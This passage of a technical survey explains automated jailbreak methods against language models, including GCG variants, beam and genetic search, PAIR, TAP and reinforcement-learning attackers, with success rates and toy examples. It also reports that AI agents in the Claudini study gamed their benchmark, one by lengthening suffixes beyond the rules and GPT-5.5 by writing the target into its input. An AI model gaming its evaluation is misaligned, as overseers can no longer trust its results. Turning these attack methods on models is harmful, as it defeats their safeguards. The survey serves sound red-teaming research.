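Neither position is always better, and a tester who tried only suffixes would have underestimated how often Qwen could fail. Moving the optimised tokens to the other end of the request sometimes helped too. Counting a success in either position raised the success rate for tokens optimised at the front from 83% to 99% on Vicuna, but by only one percentage point on Qwen and Llama 2. Testing the second position takes one more query per request.

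GCG also has the weakness of spending its whole budget on a single run. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided the same 500 steps among ten runs of 30 steps each, then continued the four most promising for another 50 each. They optimized one suffix on 20 requests to Llama 2 and tested it on HarmBench's standard set of 200. The attack success rate rose from 43.7% with a single run to 78.7%.

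Besides changing the breadth of the search, Xiao and colleagues stopped choosing between suffixes by average loss alone. The average can keep falling because the loss drops further on requests where the suffix already works, even if it doesn't improve on the difficult ones. Their rule favours suffixes that reach a low loss on many requests and do well on the hardest. Using it only to decide which runs to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only for the final choice gave 65.2%. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing well among the runs.

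Starting from a good suffix also reduces the number of search steps. Jia and colleagues began each search with a suffix that had worked on an easier request, which cut the average from 510 steps to 64 and raised the success rate from 54% to 68%. This method requires first finding a suffix that works on the easier request.

None of these changes makes the text readable. GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish with high *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A simple filter can reject them, and a tester can't learn from them whether ordinary-looking text would cause the same failure. Adding a preference for fluent text to the score improves readability, but Turbal and colleagues note that it often stops the search from forcing the target reply.

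Turbal and colleagues instead get proposals from a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it, so the proposed tokens fit the context. The search then picks among them using the target model's token probabilities, with a penalty for unlikely text. It needs no gradients from the target model. They report a higher success rate than the methods they compared it with.

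### Having AI agents rewrite the algorithm

By 2026, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to GCG and often compared them with older methods at default settings. *Claudini* (2026) tried to automate the design of new methods using AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, given the code and results of 33 earlier methods. In each round, an agent wrote a new search algorithm, ran it within a fixed computing budget, looked at the loss and tried to do better. The agents wrote only the algorithms, which then searched for the suffixes.

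In the main test, an algorithm had to choose 15 tokens that would make the model produce 10 random ones, with no other text in the prompt. Its budget was 10¹⁷ *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computation. Because the targets were random text, not harmful content, an algorithm couldn't exploit, say, the openings a model tends to use. For the same reason, the researchers removed most of the jailbreak-specific parts of earlier methods. A method that does badly on this test may therefore still be good at finding jailbreaks.

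They compared the agents with Optuna, a program that automatically tunes the settings of an existing algorithm. Optuna ran 100 trials on each of the 25 best earlier methods, and its lowest loss on the training targets was 1.41. Claude beat that with its sixth version and reached 0.12 with version 82. The table shows mean losses on new targets.

| Algorithm | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mean of all five models |
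|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned by Optuna | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Best earlier method, tuned by Optuna | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Claude's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The gains were uneven. On Llama 2, version 82 did worse than even GCG with its default settings. Its result on Llama 3 is more impressive because the agents had not used that model during development. Optuna also had a narrower task than Claude. It could change only the settings of one method at a time and did all its tuning on Qwen, whereas Claude could combine methods and worked on three models in turn.

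In the same test, a random search that computed exact losses but used no gradients ended with a mean loss of 12.33, compared with 4.43 for GCG with an equal budget. The gradient therefore helps a great deal, even though it ranks the tokens on its shortlist badly.

The agents did much better when they were given the library of earlier methods. Claude's best training loss on Qwen was 0.12 with all 33 methods and their results, and 2.12 with only GCG. For GPT-5.5, the two figures were 1.06 and 6.03. The agents that started with only GCG still had internet access, and Claude used it to find and build on another published method. The gap between 0.12 and 2.12 may therefore understate how much earlier research helped the agents.

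Most of their progress came from recombining and tuning existing methods. Version 82, the best algorithm on this test, is based on ADC, a continuous relaxation from 2024 that starts with a mixture of tokens at each position and gradually pushes it towards a single token. Continuous relaxations had failed to force a single string in the 2023 comparison, three years earlier.

The agents' few new ideas were mainly ways to restart progress when a search stalled. One counts the steps since the last improvement and replaces some tokens at random if there have been too many. Another searches until the loss levels off, changes a few tokens, searches briefly again and keeps the result if it is better. Neither was clearly decisive. The best random-target version with the counter reached a training loss of 0.37, worse than the 0.12 reached without it, though the second idea was part of the best algorithm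 from a separate run on a jailbreaking task.

The agents also found ways to improve the score without improving the search. Late in one run, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and started new searches from the best suffix that earlier searches had found. This lowered the training loss but did not help on new targets.

GPT-5.5 found a subtler shortcut. The 15-token input had room for the 10-token target, so its algorithm started with the target written into the input. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than version 82's on the same model, so testing on new targets could not expose the shortcut. The researchers told GPT-5.5 to stop and left that version out of the main comparison. Against models that developers had hardened, the agents' best algorithms beat all the earlier methods, but the shortcut did worse than the tuned earlier methods.

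### Recognising a failed search

When a search is going badly, its loss often levels off while still high. This doesn't necessarily mean that the target model is robust. In *Claudini*'s random-target test, 15 tokens were enough to force the required 10, for example by telling the model to repeat them, yet GCG's mean loss was still 4.43 when the budget ran out. Rerunning the search from different starting points can help check for this problem. If the final losses differ widely, at least some of the runs got stuck. If they are similar, the case for robustness is a little stronger, but every run may have got stuck for the same reason.

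A run can also end before the loss has had time to fall. Two teams tried GCG on Qwen3 4B with requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests. Ciosek and colleagues reported a success rate of 0%, while *Faster-GCG*, by Li and colleagues, reported 47.7%. Ciosek and colleagues' search spent about ten seconds on each request. Li and colleagues ran 500 steps per request, which took seven minutes on the somewhat larger Llama 2. They also tested the ten best suffixes for each request and gave partial credit, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the 0% alone could easily mislead readers into thinking the model is immune to GCG.

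The search sometimes finds a token sequence that has a low loss but that no user can produce by sending text. The search chooses tokens directly, whereas a user sends text that the model's tokenizer has to split into tokens again, and it may split the text differently. For example, a search might choose the two tokens "ban" and "ana", but the tokenizer may turn the text "banana" into a single token. The model then receives a different sequence from the one the search scored, and its loss may be much higher.

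To catch this, the program can convert each candidate to text and back before scoring it, and discard it if the tokens change. If the program checks only at the end, all of the best suffixes may fail. *Claudini* excluded random targets that would change but did not apply the same restriction to suffixes, so some of the low losses in that test may come from suffixes that a user could not type.

A suffix may also survive conversion to text and reach a low loss, yet make the model produce only the target opening without going on to comply. To address this, Xu and colleagues change the score during the search. At first it rewards the target opening and penalises refusals that might follow. Once the opening appears, it penalises the model's current continuation to push the search towards a different one.

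Loss is a poor way to compare models, even when it is a fair guide within one model. In the *Faster-GCG* tests, plain GCG reached a lower mean loss on Llama 2 7B (0.35) than on Gemma 3 4B (0.49), but it scored 58.2% on Llama 2 and 80.6% on Gemma. Ranking the two models by loss alone would wrongly make Llama 2 look easier to attack.

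## Beam, genetic and random search

A search without gradients can still find failures if it scores enough candidates. The methods differ mainly in how they generate new candidates and which ones they keep.

### Random search

Random search is the simplest of these methods and a useful baseline. The program replaces one or more tokens in the suffix at random, computes the target-string loss and keeps the change if the loss falls. Each attempt therefore starts from the best suffix found so far, unlike when a tester sends many random variations of one prompt.

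In the earlier colour example, a random search that starts from "and and" and changes one token at a time gets stuck. If it redraws both tokens at once, it has a 2 in 9 chance of hitting "red blue" or "blue red" on each try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that chance falls to 1 in 1.25 billion.

That helps explain why random search did so much worse than GCG in *Claudini*'s test. But random search has produced some of the highest published success rates. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a version by Andriushchenko and colleagues that reached 100% on Llama 2 and 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. This version used up to 10,000 queries per request and needed token probabilities, which most commercial services don't return. It also added its random suffix to a prompt that people had written for each model.

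The handwritten prompts probably explain much of the difference, because *Claudini*'s test did not allow them. Its random targets were also unusually hard. On JailbreakBench, Andriushchenko and colleagues' method scored between 78% and 93%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the drop to a stricter judge, but the requests also differed, which may explain part of it.

### Beam search

Beam search builds a suffix from left to right and keeps several unfinished versions at once. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, used it in a method called BEAST, which works as follows:

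1. Sample k₁ different tokens from the target model's probabilities for the token after the request. Each one begins a partial suffix.
2. For each partial suffix, sample k₂ possible next tokens from the model's probabilities.
3. Compute the loss of all k₁ × k₂ extended suffixes.
4. Keep the k₁ suffixes with the lowest loss and return to step 2, until they are 40 tokens long.

At the end, the program returns the best suffix it has scored at any length. With k₁ and k₂ both set to 15, each step scores 225 candidates. The first token needs no scoring, so there are 39 such steps and 8,775 candidates in all. By comparison, a standard GCG run computes 256,000 losses.

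BEAST needs no gradients, but it needs the target model's next-token probabilities partway through a user's message. Ordinary chat services accept only complete messages, so BEAST mainly suits models that the tester can run directly.

A wider beam succeeds more often but takes longer. On Vicuna 7B, a width of 3 gave a success rate of 66% in 10 seconds per request, and a width of 15 gave 98% in 2.65 minutes. With a one-minute limit, BEAST reached 89%. Sadasivan and colleagues used a lenient rule that counted an attack as successful if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase, but people who read 50 of the replies judged 96% of them to be jailbreaks.

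These results are now mostly of historical interest. Vicuna was easy to break even in 2024, and on Llama 2 BEAST had a success rate of only 9% in one minute and 12% in two. BEAST also scored 99% or 100% on three other models, but those models had complied with at least 93% of the requests before it added any text to them.

The same procedure works with other scores. To find one suffix for ten requests, Sadasivan and colleagues summed the model's logits over all ten before sampling each token, and summed the losses to choose between suffixes. Two suffixes found this way worked on an average of 84% of 80 new requests to Vicuna 7B. In another test, they used no target string and searched for suffixes that made the model's own answer as improbable as possible. The share of Vicuna's answers that people marked as incorrect rose from 37% to 52%.

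A beam search can drop a good beginning before later tokens lower its loss. Suppose a beam search in the colour example scores first tokens too, and finds losses of 3.9 for "and", 4.6 for "red" and 4.7 for "blue". A beam of width one keeps only "and" and never gets below 3.9. A beam of width two also keeps "red", and at the next step it finds "red blue", with a loss of 0.7. A wider beam makes this mistake less likely, but it can still drop a beginning that needs several more tokens to reach a low loss.

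BEAST can't repair such a mistake because it only adds tokens at the end. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes the same problem in a harmless setting, the search for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that responds to something in the text, such as mentions of magnets. If a feature responds only to the word "foo", a search that can only append will tend towards "foo foo foo", although changing the words before a single "foo" might work better.

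The ADAPT method also inserts tokens in the middle. It runs several beams side by side without letting them compete, so a beam that scores well early cannot displace the others. It then improves the results with gradient-guided swaps. ADAPT beat BEAST on 84% of 486 features, though this comparison doesn't show which of the changes mattered most. GCG beat BEAST on only 56%, but GCG and BEAST often failed on different features, so a tester with access to the weights has reason to run both.

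### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of complete prompts and produces new ones by combining and altering the best. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, applied this to jailbreaks. The name refers to "Do Anything Now", a family of role-playing prompts that ChatGPT users began sharing in 2022. (A gradient method from the same year is also called AutoDAN.) The basic version works as follows:

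1. Take one handwritten jailbreak prompt and have GPT-4 write variations of it. These form the starting population.
2. Compute the target-string loss for each prompt. A prompt's *fitness* is its loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better.
3. Copy the fittest 10% of the prompts, called the *elites*, into the next generation unchanged.
4. Draw parents at random to fill the remaining places. A prompt's chance of selection is proportional to e raised to the power of its fitness.
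5. Pair up the parents. In half of the pairs, on average, exchange sentences at up to five points. This step is called *crossover*.
6. Give each resulting prompt a 1% chance of *mutation*, in which GPT-4 rewrites it.

The program repeats steps 2 to 6 until the model's reply contains no refusal phrase, or for at most 100 rounds.

Suppose a developer has trained a toy model never to write "purple", and the request is "What colour is a plum?" The population consists of four prompts, each placed before the request.

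| | Prompt | Loss | Chance of selection in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Picture a fruit bowl. Reply quickly. | 1.0 | 64% |
| B | Picture a paint box. Answer briefly. | 2.0 | 24% |
| C | Imagine a garden. Answer slowly. | 3.0 | 9% |
| D | Imagine a harbour. Reply politely. | 4.0 | 3% |

The program copies A, the fittest, into the next generation. It then makes three draws, which happen to produce A, B and C. Crossing A with B gives "Picture a fruit bowl. Answer briefly." and "Picture a paint box. Reply quickly." C has no partner, but a language model rewrites it as "Imagine an orchard in autumn. Answer slowly."

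The new population is A and these three prompts. If "Picture a fruit bowl. Answer briefly." has a loss of 0.6, it becomes the elite for the next round. The best loss never rises from one generation to the next, because the best prompt always survives. In GCG, the loss can rise between steps because the search can move to a worse suffix.

Crossover alone soon runs out of new prompts. The four prompts contain four opening sentences and four closing ones, so crossover can produce only 16 combinations, and selection has already removed D's sentences. Further progress depends on mutation, which is rare. Liu and colleagues found that the loss of the basic version levelled off, which they took as a sign that the search was stuck.

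Their improved version also searches over words. It scores each word, except common ones, by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then averages this with the word's score from the previous round to smooth out chance variation. In the example, "Picture" scores −1.5 and "Imagine" scores −3.5. The program then replaces words in other prompts with high-scoring near-synonyms, so C might become "Picture a garden. Answer slowly." It does this five times for every round of crossover, which gives crossover new sentences to recombine. The loss of this two-level version kept falling after the basic version's had stalled.

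The starting prompts raised the success rate more than the second level did. The table shows the success rate on Llama 2 7B, measured by phrase matching, as Liu and colleagues added each part.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt, no search | 2% |
| Genetic search from a plain prompt of similar length | 27% |
| Genetic search from the handwritten prompt | 42% |
| The same, with GPT-4 writing the variations | 56% |
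| The same, with the word-level search | 61% |

The handwritten prompt almost never worked on Llama 2 by itself, but starting the search from it raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, so a prompt that fails can still be close to one that succeeds. The variety of the starting population also mattered. In a separate test on 100 requests, the basic search succeeded 51% of the time when GPT-4 wrote the starting variations and 33% when a program made them by swapping in dictionary synonyms.

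This makes the results of a genetic search harder to interpret. A high success rate partly reflects what people already knew about breaking similar models, and a low one may mean only that the starting prompts were out of date. A test report should therefore also give the success rate of the starting prompts on their own, as Liu and colleagues did.

The second level could add little on Vicuna, where the success rate was already 97.3% without it and rose to 97.7% with it. When GPT-4 judged whether the replies answered the request, adding the second level lowered the rate from 95.0% to 91.7%, so a better search for low loss did not produce more real failures. Liu and colleagues left out Llama 2's system prompt in these tests, and they report that the genetic search did poorly when the model had a robust system prompt.

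Later papers disagree about what access AutoDAN needs. Alotaibi and Ahmed list it as a white-box method that requires gradients, while others call it black-box. Its published algorithm uses the target-string loss but no gradients, so a tester needs the probabilities of the target tokens.

### Why readable text matters

A simple *perplexity filter* can catch GCG's gibberish. It uses a language model to compute each input's perplexity and rejects inputs above a threshold. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so a text in which every token has a probability of 1 in 40 has a perplexity of 40.

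Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2. The handwritten prompt scored 23, AutoDAN's prompts averaged between 37 and 54 depending on the version and the target model, and GCG's averaged between 459 and 1,532. They then set a perplexity filter's threshold based on ordinary wordings of harmful requests. With this filter, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 45% to zero, while the two-level AutoDAN's stayed at 61%.

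BEAST falls between the two because it samples tokens that the model rates as likely but keeps whichever ones lower the loss. A larger k₂ allows less likely tokens. When Sadasivan and colleagues set their filter at the highest perplexity of any unaltered request, BEAST's one-minute success rate on Vicuna fell from 89% to 70%. None of these searches took the filter into account while running, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work against an adaptive attack.

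Readable failures are also closer to what ordinary users send, and a developer who can read the prompt is more likely to work out what went wrong. But a prompt with low perplexity can still be atypical. AutoDAN, for example, evolves its fluent prompts from text that someone wrote to defeat a model's rules.

Readable prompts may also work on more requests. Liu and colleagues took the prompt found for each request and tried it on the next 20. On Vicuna, AutoDAN's prompts worked 81% of the time and GCG's suffixes 31%. AutoDAN's starting prompt may also explain part of the gap, because people had written it to work on any request, and it succeeded 34% of the time on its own.

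Requiring readable text can make a search weaker. In their feature tests, Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text to GCG's score, and the stronger the penalty, the worse the search did. Three raters also found the penalised texts no easier to interpret than those found without the penalty. BEAST and AutoDAN avoid the penalty by proposing fairly fluent text, but can therefore miss failures that only strange strings cause. If a developer's users include people who attack the model with software, a search restricted to readable text covers only part of the risk.

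### Keeping the population varied

Selection reduces a population's diversity. The fittest prompts leave the most descendants, so after enough rounds nearly every member may be a small variation on one ancestor. Crossover then achieves nothing, since swapping sentences between near-copies produces another near-copy. The algorithm is in effect searching slowly around a single prompt, and it may find the same failure many times, as Perez and colleagues' question-writer did.

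*ToxSearch*, by Shelar and Desell, evolves questions to draw toxic replies from Llama 3.1 8B. Early versions kept a population of fixed size, which quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic replies. Shelar and Desell replaced the fixed size with thresholds tied to the best score so far. A prompt counts as an elite if it scores at least 70% of the best, and the program removes it if it scores 3% or less. If the best score is 0.5, every prompt that scores 0.35 or more is an elite, so near-copies of the best prompt can't fill a limited number of places. The program also chooses more parents from outside the elites when five generations pass without a new best score. Shelar and Desell describe the improvement but don't measure it against the earlier versions.

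Over ten runs, all 12 methods of producing new prompts led, on average, to less toxic replies than the parent prompts did. The average drop ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 across methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search made progress only because selection kept the rare new prompts that led to more toxic replies.

Small word changes were the most efficient way to produce new elites. Replacing a word with its opposite put 6.3% of the new prompts among the elites, and under 5% of its attempts were unusable. Showing the language model the ten most toxic prompts and asking for another had a slightly higher rate, 8.3%, but 44% of those attempts were unusable, often because the model refused to write them. The most successful prompts over all ten runs scored only between 0.28 and 0.60 for toxicity. Shelar and Desell scored each prompt on a single randomly sampled reply, so some prompts may have become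 elites by chance.

*Quality-diversity search* selects for variety by keeping an archive of prompts that differ in chosen ways, instead of a single ranking. The archive can be a grid with types of risk as rows and styles of prompt as columns, where each cell holds the best prompt found for that combination. Shelar and Desell credit Samvelyan and colleagues' Rainbow Teaming (2024) with bringing this approach to red teaming, to stop a search from repeating one kind of attack.

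A toy version might test a model that must never write "purple" or "banana", using prompts written as questions, stories or lists.

| | Question | Story | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"purple"** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **"banana"** | 0.3 | empty | 0.7 |

The numbers are the scores of the best prompts so far, where 1 means certain failure. In each round, the program takes a prompt from the archive and has a language model rewrite it to fit some cell, perhaps turning the "purple" question into a story about bananas. It scores the new prompt and stores it if the cell is empty or the new score is higher. A story that scores 0.3 for "purple" replaces the one with 0.2, although an ordinary genetic algorithm would probably have discarded it for scoring far below 0.9. That story may later lead to a failure that the search would not have reached from the question.

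The finished grid is also more useful to report than a list of the highest-scoring prompts, because it shows where the search found failures and where it didn't. But it guarantees variety only in the dimensions the tester chose. Two cells may contain the same attack in different words, and an empty or low-scoring cell may mean the search made few attempts there.

Keeping separate groups is simpler and doesn't require the tester to name the categories in advance. ADAPT reserves places for the best members of each group and limits how many more any group can have. Cardoso and colleagues blame the weak results of an earlier evolutionary method partly on its single shared ranking, which filled the population with minor variations of one prompt.

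### Evolutionary methods of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly replace the target-string loss with scores computed from the reply, so they can test models that return only text. *FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a jailbreak template, as AutoDAN does, and changes characters, words or whole sentences. It discards any version that has drifted too far in meaning from the original, and it doesn't use crossover. Each generation has ten prompts, including two elites, and the search runs for at most five generations.

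ForgeDAN scores each prompt by how similar in meaning the model's reply is to a reference answer to the harmful request. The score is the cosine similarity between RoBERTa embeddings of the two texts. If the reference were "Plums are purple", the reply "Plums are a dark colour" should score higher than "I can't help with that". This gives the search some guidance before any prompt has succeeded, but prompts that draw the same refusal all get the same score. Two classifiers then check the reply to the highest-scoring prompt, one for whether the model complied and one for whether the content is harmful. The search stops if the reply meets both conditions.

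| Target model | ForgeDAN | AutoDAN | Handwritten prompts | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 11% | 24% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 27% | 41% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 17% | 4% | 2% |

The older methods look suspiciously weak in this comparison. On Gemma and Qwen, AutoDAN did worse than handwritten prompts of the kind it starts from. GCG's success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B was 2%, while Eddoubi and colleagues measured 45% on the same model. They used different requests and a different judge, but those differences hardly explain such a large gap. ForgeDAN's success rate also depends on the judge, because the classifiers that stopped its searches also determined what counted as a success.

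Cheng and colleagues then replaced one part of ForgeDAN at a time. Limiting the alterations to synonyms changed little, and success rates stayed between 56% and 98%. Replacing the similarity score with a loss like AutoDAN's cut the rate on Gemma from 98% to 6%. Replacing the two classifiers with a list of refusal phrases cut the rate on Qwen from 88% to 2%, presumably because the search kept stopping at replies that avoided those phrases but weren't harmful. AutoDAN uses the same kind of stopping rule, which may be one reason it performed poorly. In ForgeDAN at least, how the program scored and checked replies mattered far more than how it altered the prompts.

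REPRO, Alotaibi and Ahmed's method, uses a small language model with 7 billion parameters to generate most of its variations. For crossover, the model takes two or three successful prompts, identifies what each contributes and writes a new prompt that combines them. If one prompt asks for a one-word answer and another describes a bowl of plums, the model could write a coherent prompt with both features, whereas mechanically swapping sentences might produce nonsense.

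The program also learns which strategies for rewriting prompts work best. It gives each strategy a weight that is, slightly simplified,

0.4 × past success + 0.4 × relevance to the latest refusal + 0.2 × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of attempts so far and n is the number that used this strategy. The last term favours strategies that the program has rarely tried. After 100 attempts, it adds 0.21 to the weight of a strategy used four times and only 0.05 to that of one used 64 times. To keep the population varied, the program measures how similar the prompts are in meaning, makes more changes when they become too alike, and partly restarts the search if progress stops.

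Alotaibi and Ahmed report a 100% success rate on all 36 models they tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. On the five models with query logs, the median was 24 queries per request. The population usually has 24 prompts, so in more than half of those cases a starting prompt worked before any evolution took place. The starting population often included prompts that had succeeded on earlier requests, and the program carried what it had learnt from one model to the next. The median therefore reflects the accumulated library more than the search. The hardest case took 5,589 queries.

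The 100% success rate also depends on REPRO's judge, because each search ran until that judge accepted a reply. The researchers had GPT-4 and another model re-mark a sample of 365 replies. They state that their own judge was the strictest of the three, but their table shows the opposite. Their judge marked 237 replies as successes, while GPT-4 marked 189. GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 (23%), so a stricter judge would probably have found a success rate well below 100% for the same prompts.

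A smaller test that removed one component at a time gives a better idea of what the evolutionary part contributes. It used 50 requests, no saved prompts and at most 100 rounds.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 98% |
| No crossover | 90% | 90% |
| Strategies chosen at random | 88% | 90% |
| No elites | 90% | 94% |
| No analysis of refusals | 100% | 94% |

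Each figure comes from a single run, and none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Crossover and the learned choice of strategy probably help, since removing either lowered the success rate on both models. But the search still succeeded on at least 88% of requests with either one removed, so most of its successes did not depend on any one refinement.

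## Search led by an attacker LLM

Most evolutionary searches use a language model only to reword prompts. An attacker LLM can also read the target model's replies and use them to choose what to try next. For example, if a refusal identifies one phrase as the problem, the attacker can drop it. This method works on any model that returns text, and its prompts are ordinary sentences that a developer can read.

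### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It repeats four steps:

1. The attacker LLM, whose instructions state the goal, writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies. It sees only this prompt and none of the earlier attempts.
3. A judge marks the reply as a success or a failure.
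4. After a failure, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker tries again.

With each new prompt, the attacker also writes a short assessment of how it improves on the previous ones. In a toy run against a model that must never write "purple", the attacker might first ask what colour a plum is. The target replies that it can't name the colour of that fruit. The judge marks this as a failure, like any other refusal, but the wording suggests that mentioning a fruit helped the target recognise what the question was after, so the attacker next asks what colour red and blue paint make.

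PAIR runs many such conversations, or *streams*, in parallel, each with its own history. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of up to three prompts each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. They preferred many short streams because successes came most often from the first or second prompt in a stream. The first prompt can't use feedback, so part of PAIR's success comes from making many fresh attempts.

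The streams differ partly because they use three versions of the attacker's instructions, each suggesting a different style of persuasion. The role-play version alone produced 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna 13B.

With Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% of the 100 JailbreakBench requests to Vicuna, 73% to Gemini Pro and 48% to GPT-4, but only 4% to Llama 2 and none to Claude 2. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because it raised few false alarms. In their tests it also missed 47% of real jailbreaks, so some searches probably continued after they had succeeded or were wrongly counted as failures.

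The researchers also removed parts of the attacker's instructions. Against Vicuna, the success rate was 93% with the full instructions, 87% without the self-assessment and 76% without the examples. The same full instructions had scored 88% in the main test, so the six-point drop without the self-assessment may be chance.

### TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, added branching and pruning to PAIR. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), has three main settings. The *branching factor* b is the number of revisions the attacker writes of each prompt, the *width* w is the largest number of prompts that the search keeps after a round, and the *depth* d is the largest number of rounds. Each round goes as follows:

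1. **Branch.** The attacker writes b revisions of every prompt still in the search, using the history of that branch.
2. **Prune for relevance.** An evaluator LLM deletes revisions that no longer ask for what the goal requires. The program has not yet sent these to the target, so they use no queries.
3. **Query and score.** The target replies to the remaining prompts, and the evaluator grades each reply from 1 to 10. A grade of 10 counts as a success and ends the search.
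4. **Prune by score.** The program keeps the w prompts with the highest grades.

TAP is in effect a beam search in which each step produces a whole prompt instead of a token. The tree below shows a toy search with b = 2, w = 2 and d = 3, where the goal is to make the target write "purple". The numbers are invented grades.

```
Goal: make the target write "purple"
├─ "What colour is a plum?"  3
│  ├─ "How does a plum taste?"  off topic, not sent
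│  └─ "What colour is plum jam?"  4
│     ├─ "What goes into plum jam?"  off topic, not sent
│     └─ "What colour is dark plum jam?"  4
└─ "Name a colour."  2
   ├─ "Name a dark colour."  1, dropped for its low grade
   └─ "What do red and blue make?"  6
      ├─ "What do red and blue paint make?"  6
      └─ "In one word, what do red and blue make?"  10, success
```

The attacker wrote ten prompts and the evaluator deleted two, so the search used eight queries, two in the first round and three in each of the others. In general, the search sends at most b × min(w, bʳ⁻¹) queries in round r. Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10, which allows 4 queries in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight, or 340 in all.

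*Tree of Attacks: Jailbreaking Black-Box LLMs Automatically* compared TAP with PAIR on nine models. TAP had a higher success rate on all of them, including 94% against 78% on GPT-4o and 60% against 24% on Claude 3 Opus. To find out why, the paper tested one version of TAP without branching and another without relevance pruning, using 50 harmful requests against GPT-4 Turbo. A search without branching sends far fewer queries, so that version was run 40 times per request, and a request counted as a success if any run succeeded.

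| Version | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No relevance pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching clearly helped. Relevance pruning more than halved the queries, but its effect on success is less certain because 84% and 72% differ by only six requests. It may help by stopping off-topic prompts from filling all ten places and pushing out the relevant ones. The version without relevance pruning still kept the ten best-graded prompts, so the experiment did not test pruning by score.

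The query averages may understate how many queries failed searches use. Without relevance pruning, a failed search should use all 340 queries. The 28% of searches that failed should alone bring the average to about 95, well above the reported 55.

These comparisons lack an important control, an attacker that makes the same number of attempts without seeing any feedback. *Red-TTT* (2026) included one. With 120 attempts per request, PAIR succeeded 14% of the time, TAP 15%, and independent attempts by the same attackers 56%, averaged over four target models and three attackers based on Qwen 2.5 7B. A model that small may be bad at learning from a long history of failures, so a stronger attacker might do better with PAIR or TAP. But unless a test report includes this control, readers can't tell whether the search was any better than repeated sampling.

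### Training the attacker

PAIR and TAP don't change the attacker's weights, so whatever the attacker learns about the target is lost when the conversation ends. *Reinforcement learning* updates the weights to make the attacker more likely to write prompts that earn a high reward.

If the reward measures only success, training does not push the attacker to find a second trick once one works. Perez and colleagues' question-writer became repetitive in this way. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates the choice of goal from the search for a prompt that achieves it, to prevent this repetition.

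First, a language model writes a long list of varied goals, each with a test for success. One harmless example is the goal "persuade the user to do daily exercise", with the test "urges daily exercise". The program gives the attacker the goal and a simple example prompt. An LLM grader then answers yes or no to whether the target's reply passes the test, and the grader's probability of "yes" is the success reward.

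Different goals can still lead to prompts in the same style. The researchers therefore had the attacker make several attempts at each goal and rewarded later ones for differing from those before. To compare style and not subject, they took each prompt's embedding and removed the part that the embeddings of the goals could account for. The diversity reward, slightly simplified, is

diversity = 1 − (highest style similarity to any earlier attempt)

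The program multiplies this style difference by the success reward and by a penalty for long prompts. The first attempt has nothing to differ from, so its reward instead includes a term for staying close to the example prompt. Suppose, ignoring length, that an attacker repeats a reliable style, with a success reward of 0.9 and a style similarity of 0.8 to an earlier attempt. It earns 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. A less reliable prompt in a new style, with a success reward of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2, earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40. If the program averaged the terms instead, the attacker could score fairly well on success alone.

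Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows averages over ten attempts per goal, and higher diversity figures mean more varied prompts.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained by reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also penalised for repeating earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
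| Generated goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts, overall diversity reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, several attempts, style diversity reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method (last row) had a success rate 17 percentage points lower, but its prompts were much more diverse in style. Results varied considerably between training runs, especially for the attacker penalized for repetition.

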